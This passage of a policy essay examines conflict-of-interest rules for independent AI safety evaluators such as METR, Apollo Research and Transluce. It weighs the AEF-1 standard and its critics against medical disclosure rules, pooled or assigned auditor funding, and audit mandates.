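METR's rules used to be looser. It was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts together made up less than half of its funding. It said at the time that it was not immune from conflicting incentives, and that a shortage of money was limiting its hiring because it competes for staff with companies that pay far more. Refusing employees' gifts would therefore have made hiring harder.

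The change fits METR's stated principle, but circumstances probably mattered too. METR now reviews companies' arguments about safety as well as testing their models, so a donor at Anthropic might have written part of what METR is reviewing. Employees' shares have also become so valuable that a few donors could supply much of a small group's budget. And METR now raises enough from other donors to turn down employees' donations.

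The ban is easy to explain and check, but it covers a junior programmer at Anthropic who wants to give $500 and does not cover an outside investor with a billion dollars in Anthropic shares.

Apollo Research, by contrast, believes evaluators should earn a fair price for their work, as people do in larger and older industries. It accepts payment by the client until the field develops a better arrangement. It refuses work that would misrepresent its results and promises to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations, which could start if evaluators competed for clients by being lenient.

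Transluce mostly relies on disclosure, but it refuses money that would give a donor editorial control or put a line of research off limits. If a company pays for an evaluation, it must disclose the payment too, including when it uses the result to satisfy a regulator. The recusal rule also covers financial interests held through a spouse, partner or dependent, and the policy applies to board members and contractors as well as employees.

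Transluce also promises to disclose, alongside its findings, any funding from the company it evaluated, that company's immediate competitors, or the employees of either. In November 2026, ten days after Transluce last revised the policy, its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project to review how OpenAI tests its own models for deception and manipulation. If Transluce treats the project as an evaluation under its policy, it should disclose the donations it has received from OpenAI and Anthropic employees alongside the results.

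One argument for accepting such gifts is that people inside the companies may understand the dangers best, and that many employees giving separately have less power over a group than one very rich donor. This argument is weaker when the employees all hold shares in the same company.

### AEF-1 and its critic

The Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the evaluators wrote their own standard. Many professions began by writing their own standards, which tends to produce rules that existing members can already meet.

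Three of AEF-1's requirements concern conflicts of interest. The company under evaluation must not have exercised organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. It must also clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The standard comes with a checklist of questions, which METR filled in for its Frontier Risk Report.

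After Bak-Coleman published his map of the Forum's funders, people involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. On 3 December 2026 he published a critique describing several gaps in the standard.

His best-supported complaint is about timing. One checklist question is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, just finished consulting for it, or is waiting for a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. METR still answered "No" when a member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist for the Frontier Risk Report omits Tom Cunningham's recent work at OpenAI.

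Those two cases differ, however, because METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere in the same report, so a careful reader would learn about them despite the "No". AEF-1's general duty to disclose is meant for such cases, and a defender could argue that the standard worked. But a general duty depends on the evaluator recognizing a conflict, whereas a specific question prompts every evaluator to consider it. The Forum could close this gap by extending the question to cover the last few years and any current job talks.

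Ties to family, friends and colleagues are harder to cover. Bak-Coleman gives an invented example in which a brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favorable report. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. A rule like Transluce's, which covers spouses and dependents, would not cover the sister either.

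He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require an evaluator to disclose its donors' stakes in AI companies. This matters because some of the field's largest donors were early investors in Anthropic. An evaluator could fully comply with the standard while getting most of its budget from an Anthropic shareholder. Investigating every small donor's portfolio would be impractical, but an evaluator could reasonably ask about the investments of any donor who supplies more than, say, a tenth of its income.

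Better wording can't close every gap. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. A company can also reduce access during a project. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project, which could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

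Apollo could publicly disclose the limits on its access because it had negotiated the right to do so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency", meaning freedom to explain the conditions and limits of its work. The right doesn't restore the access, but it keeps readers from mistaking a limited investigation for a thorough one. Apollo had also worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies. Journals often count joint research as a tie, but Apollo's published norms don't mention it.

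Apollo's norms and Transluce's policy also don't mention shared beliefs. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. Legal obligations to a former employer are easier to write into a rule than beliefs. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, sold all of her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. But she had also signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when she left, and the company later told her it would release her from it. Such an agreement is relevant to any evaluation of the company, whether or not a court would enforce it.

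### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, is Bak-Coleman's example of the weak treatment of competitors, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025.

AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it would not by itself prevent a competitor from doing so. For example, OpenAI could control a group that assesses Anthropic. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still let Goodfire do the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

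METR's rules would not allow it to take any investment from Anthropic. Apollo refuses investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so it could have taken Anthropic's money and still assessed OpenAI if it had no plans to assess Anthropic. Transluce would have to disclose the investment with its findings if it counts an investment as funding.

It is unclear which way Goodfire might be biased. Because Anthropic owns part of it, Goodfire might be hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. But OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which could give Goodfire's other shareholders a reason to keep OpenAI friendly. OpenAI may have thought about such conflicts, since the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period is usually a wait before somebody may move between an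 overseer and the company it oversees. AEF-1's employment question leaves the problem of such moves open.

The conflict is also less serious than it sounds because Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who can reject findings they think are wrong. It would matter much more if Goodfire publicly judged whether OpenAI's models were safe.

### What medicine asks for

Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with rules from medicine and science, which address many of the same problems more briefly. The policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is about one page long, while AEF-1 is about 19. He also notes that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, although other fields have studied conflicts of interest for decades.

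The journal *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted the manuscript. Cunningham's job at OpenAI would fall well within that period.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines together, count a panel member's relationship with a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. Someone with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Under a similar rule for AI, Goodfire's staff could report what they found inside an OpenAI model, but people with no stake in either company would decide whether the model was safe.

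These rules are clearer than AEF-1, but authors often ignore them, as Bak-Coleman showed by counting undeclared ties in social media research. Adding a 48-month rule to AEF-1 would help only if someone checked the answers. Employment history is fairly easy to check from public profiles, but talks about a possible job are nearly impossible to verify.

Medicine also has many more people to choose from, so a heart association that takes away one cardiologist's vote can find another cardiologist.

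### One evaluator under each rule

Suppose an evaluator left an AI company fourteen months ago and sold her shares. She now works for a nonprofit that has assigned her to assess the company's newest model, and she is discussing a new job at the company. The nonprofit's largest donor has never worked for the company but owns a large block of its shares. The table shows what would happen under each set of rules.

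| Rules | Her old job | Her job talks | The donor's shares | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Depends on whether a reasonable outsider would trust the report less | Almost certainly fail the outsider test, so METR must recuse her or disclose them | Not covered by the ban on employees' gifts | She may stay, and readers learn of the talks |
| Apollo Research | No recusal, since she kept no financial interest | Recusal if Apollo counts a possible salary as a financial interest | Not covered by the ban on grants from the company | Depends on how Apollo defines a financial interest |
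| Transluce | She reports it, and Transluce decides what to do | She reports them, and Transluce decides what to do | Not in the published share, because the donor was never an employee | She may stay under extra supervision |
| AEF-1 | "No" on the checklist | "No" on the checklist | No requirement to disclose them | A clean checklist, unless the general duty to disclose leads the evaluator to add more |

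None of the four rules is certain to take her off the work, even though she might be negotiating her salary with the people she is judging. METR's rule comes closest because it doesn't depend on a list of forbidden ties. But it relies on METR's staff to imagine what an outsider would think, and they may be more forgiving of a colleague than an outsider would be.

Her old job matters least. Under the *PNAS* rule she would have to disclose it, because she left fourteen months ago and the rule covers the past 48 months. Readers could then decide whether to worry about it, and some might think better of the report because she knows the company.

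None of the four rules covers the donor's shares. METR's outsider test, at least in the passage Bak-Coleman quotes, concerns the staff who work on an assessment, so it would not cover them. The shares may also be the tie with the widest effect, since they could influence which projects the nonprofit takes on, not just this one. However, the evaluator may not know what the donor owns, in which case the shares can't influence her directly.

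A stricter rule could combine the best parts of these policies. The nonprofit would disclose jobs from the last four years, recuse anyone in job talks until the talks end, and publish its main donors' known stakes in the companies it assesses. She would lose this assignment but could still assess other companies, and readers would learn about the donor. But the nonprofit would lose one of the few people who know how the company tests its models, possibly a few weeks before the report is due.

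### Paying evaluators without choosing them

Some proposals would change who pays evaluators, so that there is less to disclose. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. It argues that donations have kept independent assessment going so far but are too unpredictable and small to support a larger field. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI companies, would convene its founding members and provide the initial funding.

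Pooling the companies' payments weakens the link between a report and a fee, because no single company would pay the group that assesses it. The industry would still have influence, since a fund run by the companies' own association could favor evaluators whom all the companies found easy to work with. Pooling would also replace several sources of bias with one that all the evaluators share, which would make agreement among them weaker evidence.

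*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), a proposal by policy writers Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, goes further by taking the choice of evaluator away from the company. It describes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that chose to take part, and assign an auditor to each audit. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this to cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products as safe.

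Assigning auditors, unlike disclosure, gives them much less reason to be tactful, because they don't need the company's goodwill to get the next job. The best evidence comes from an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed rate from a central pool, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

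The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. A reading from a chimney is also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developers. Still, the experiment suggests that who chooses and pays an auditor can matter a great deal, even when the auditors' training stays the same.

The American proposal also has weaknesses. Companies could decline to join, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to decline. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence, so they want the government to supervise private auditors instead of doing the audits itself. But the same influence could reach a clearinghouse. A neutral body could also assign a company auditors who don't understand its systems, especially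 in the first years.

Full public funding, as at the UK AI Security Institute, would not remove the government's own interests, and public salaries may be too low to compete with those at AI companies.

### The Forum's letter on embedding

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. It had more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and later passed 200. All of them signed in a personal capacity. Some, such as Arvind Narayanan, are skeptical of claims about catastrophic risk, so the letter's support extends beyond the evaluators who would get the work.

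To keep evaluators independent, the signatories ask that frontier companies not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on the findings. These conditions go beyond AEF-1's ban on control because they also cover unrelated business. Accenture, which earns money by helping customers adopt AI, might have trouble meeting them as an evaluator of Anthropic. Goodfire probably could, because a minority investment is not ownership. The letter does not mention shares held by donors.

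Other conditions address a company's power over its evaluators. The signatories want evaluators to have as much access as highly privileged employees and to be able to talk to the company's board without going through management. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests such as security and intellectual property. The signatories also want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding they can count on even after an unflattering report. If companies met these conditions, evaluators would have less to fear from displeasing them.

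Doing what the letter asks would create risks for the companies. A rival could learn a great deal from one careless evaluator with privileged access, and a board that hears directly from outsiders may get complaints that its managers could have resolved. The letter doesn't oblige any company to agree, and Anthropic could defend its November redactions as protecting intellectual property.

The signatories also ask companies to embed several organizations and let them say where they disagree. This is probably the most useful condition for readers who can't see the evidence, because it would provide the second opinion that METR's November assessment lacked, as long as the evaluators had different donors. But each additional team takes up employees' time and adds people who could leak secrets.

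### Audits and the law

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, wants independent audits of AI companies to become routine. He launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The framework he developed with colleagues defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a company's safety and security claims, based on deep access to confidential information. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from time-limited examinations of a system to continuous checks using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

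These levels let readers judge a report on grounds other than the evaluator's friends or donors. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and relied on the company's own measurements, so it would probably rank near the bottom however independent METR was. A badly conflicted evaluator can do a thorough audit, so readers would need to know both the level and the evaluator's ties. The higher levels would need many more skilled auditors than exist now, and companies would have to grant access they have so far mostly withheld. Under a rule against recent employees, Brundage could not have audited OpenAI for some years after leaving.

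The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require outside audits of AI companies' testing, according to Fortune. But under the code of practice for complying with the act, companies whose models could pose systemic risks have to give external evaluators free access to test them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

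Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028. Companies will then no longer be able to respond to an unwelcome report by giving up audits, as they can now, but they could still replace the auditor if they choose their own auditors. Financial auditors have worked under the threat of replacement for decades, despite accreditation and legal penalties.

A mandate could also create demand for evaluators faster than the field can train them. Companies would then have to choose between a few experienced evaluators with many industry ties and a larger number of inexperienced new firms, some of which might sell quick approvals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company might cite a clean but shallow audit in its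 defense after an accident.

### The cost of excluding everyone with a tie

Any of these remedies could include a ban on evaluators with ties to AI companies. The strictest ban would exclude anyone who had worked for an AI company, befriended its staff or taken money from its shareholders. That would probably exclude most of the people who now test advanced models.

The earlier calculation shows when such a ban would leave readers worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experienced evaluator gets the result "fast" 80% of the time when AI progress is fast and 10% of the time when it is slow. Because of her ties, there is a 15% chance that she reports "fast" whatever she finds. Her "fast" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.83 / 0.235, or about 3.5. A less skilled replacement without ties gets "fast" 65% of the time when progress is fast and 25% of the time when it is slow, for a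 ratio of 2.6. Readers therefore learn more from the experienced evaluator, unless the chance that she reports "fast" whatever she finds is above about 25%.

The calculation leaves out legitimacy. An official who has to defend a decision to skeptical voters may prefer the replacement's report, because nobody can dismiss it by pointing to the author's old job. The replacement will also improve with practice, and a field that always prefers today's experts will never train new ones.

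Narrower rules would exclude much less expertise. A former OpenAI employee could stay off assessments of OpenAI for four years and still assess Anthropic or Google, though the heart associations' treatment of competitors would count against even that. Or an evaluator could adapt the associations' voting rule, so that people with ties explain the evidence and colleagues without them write the conclusion. That would keep most of the expertise, but it requires at least one colleague without ties who understands the evidence well enough to disagree. Small teams may not have one, and METR's assessment of Anthropic had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.
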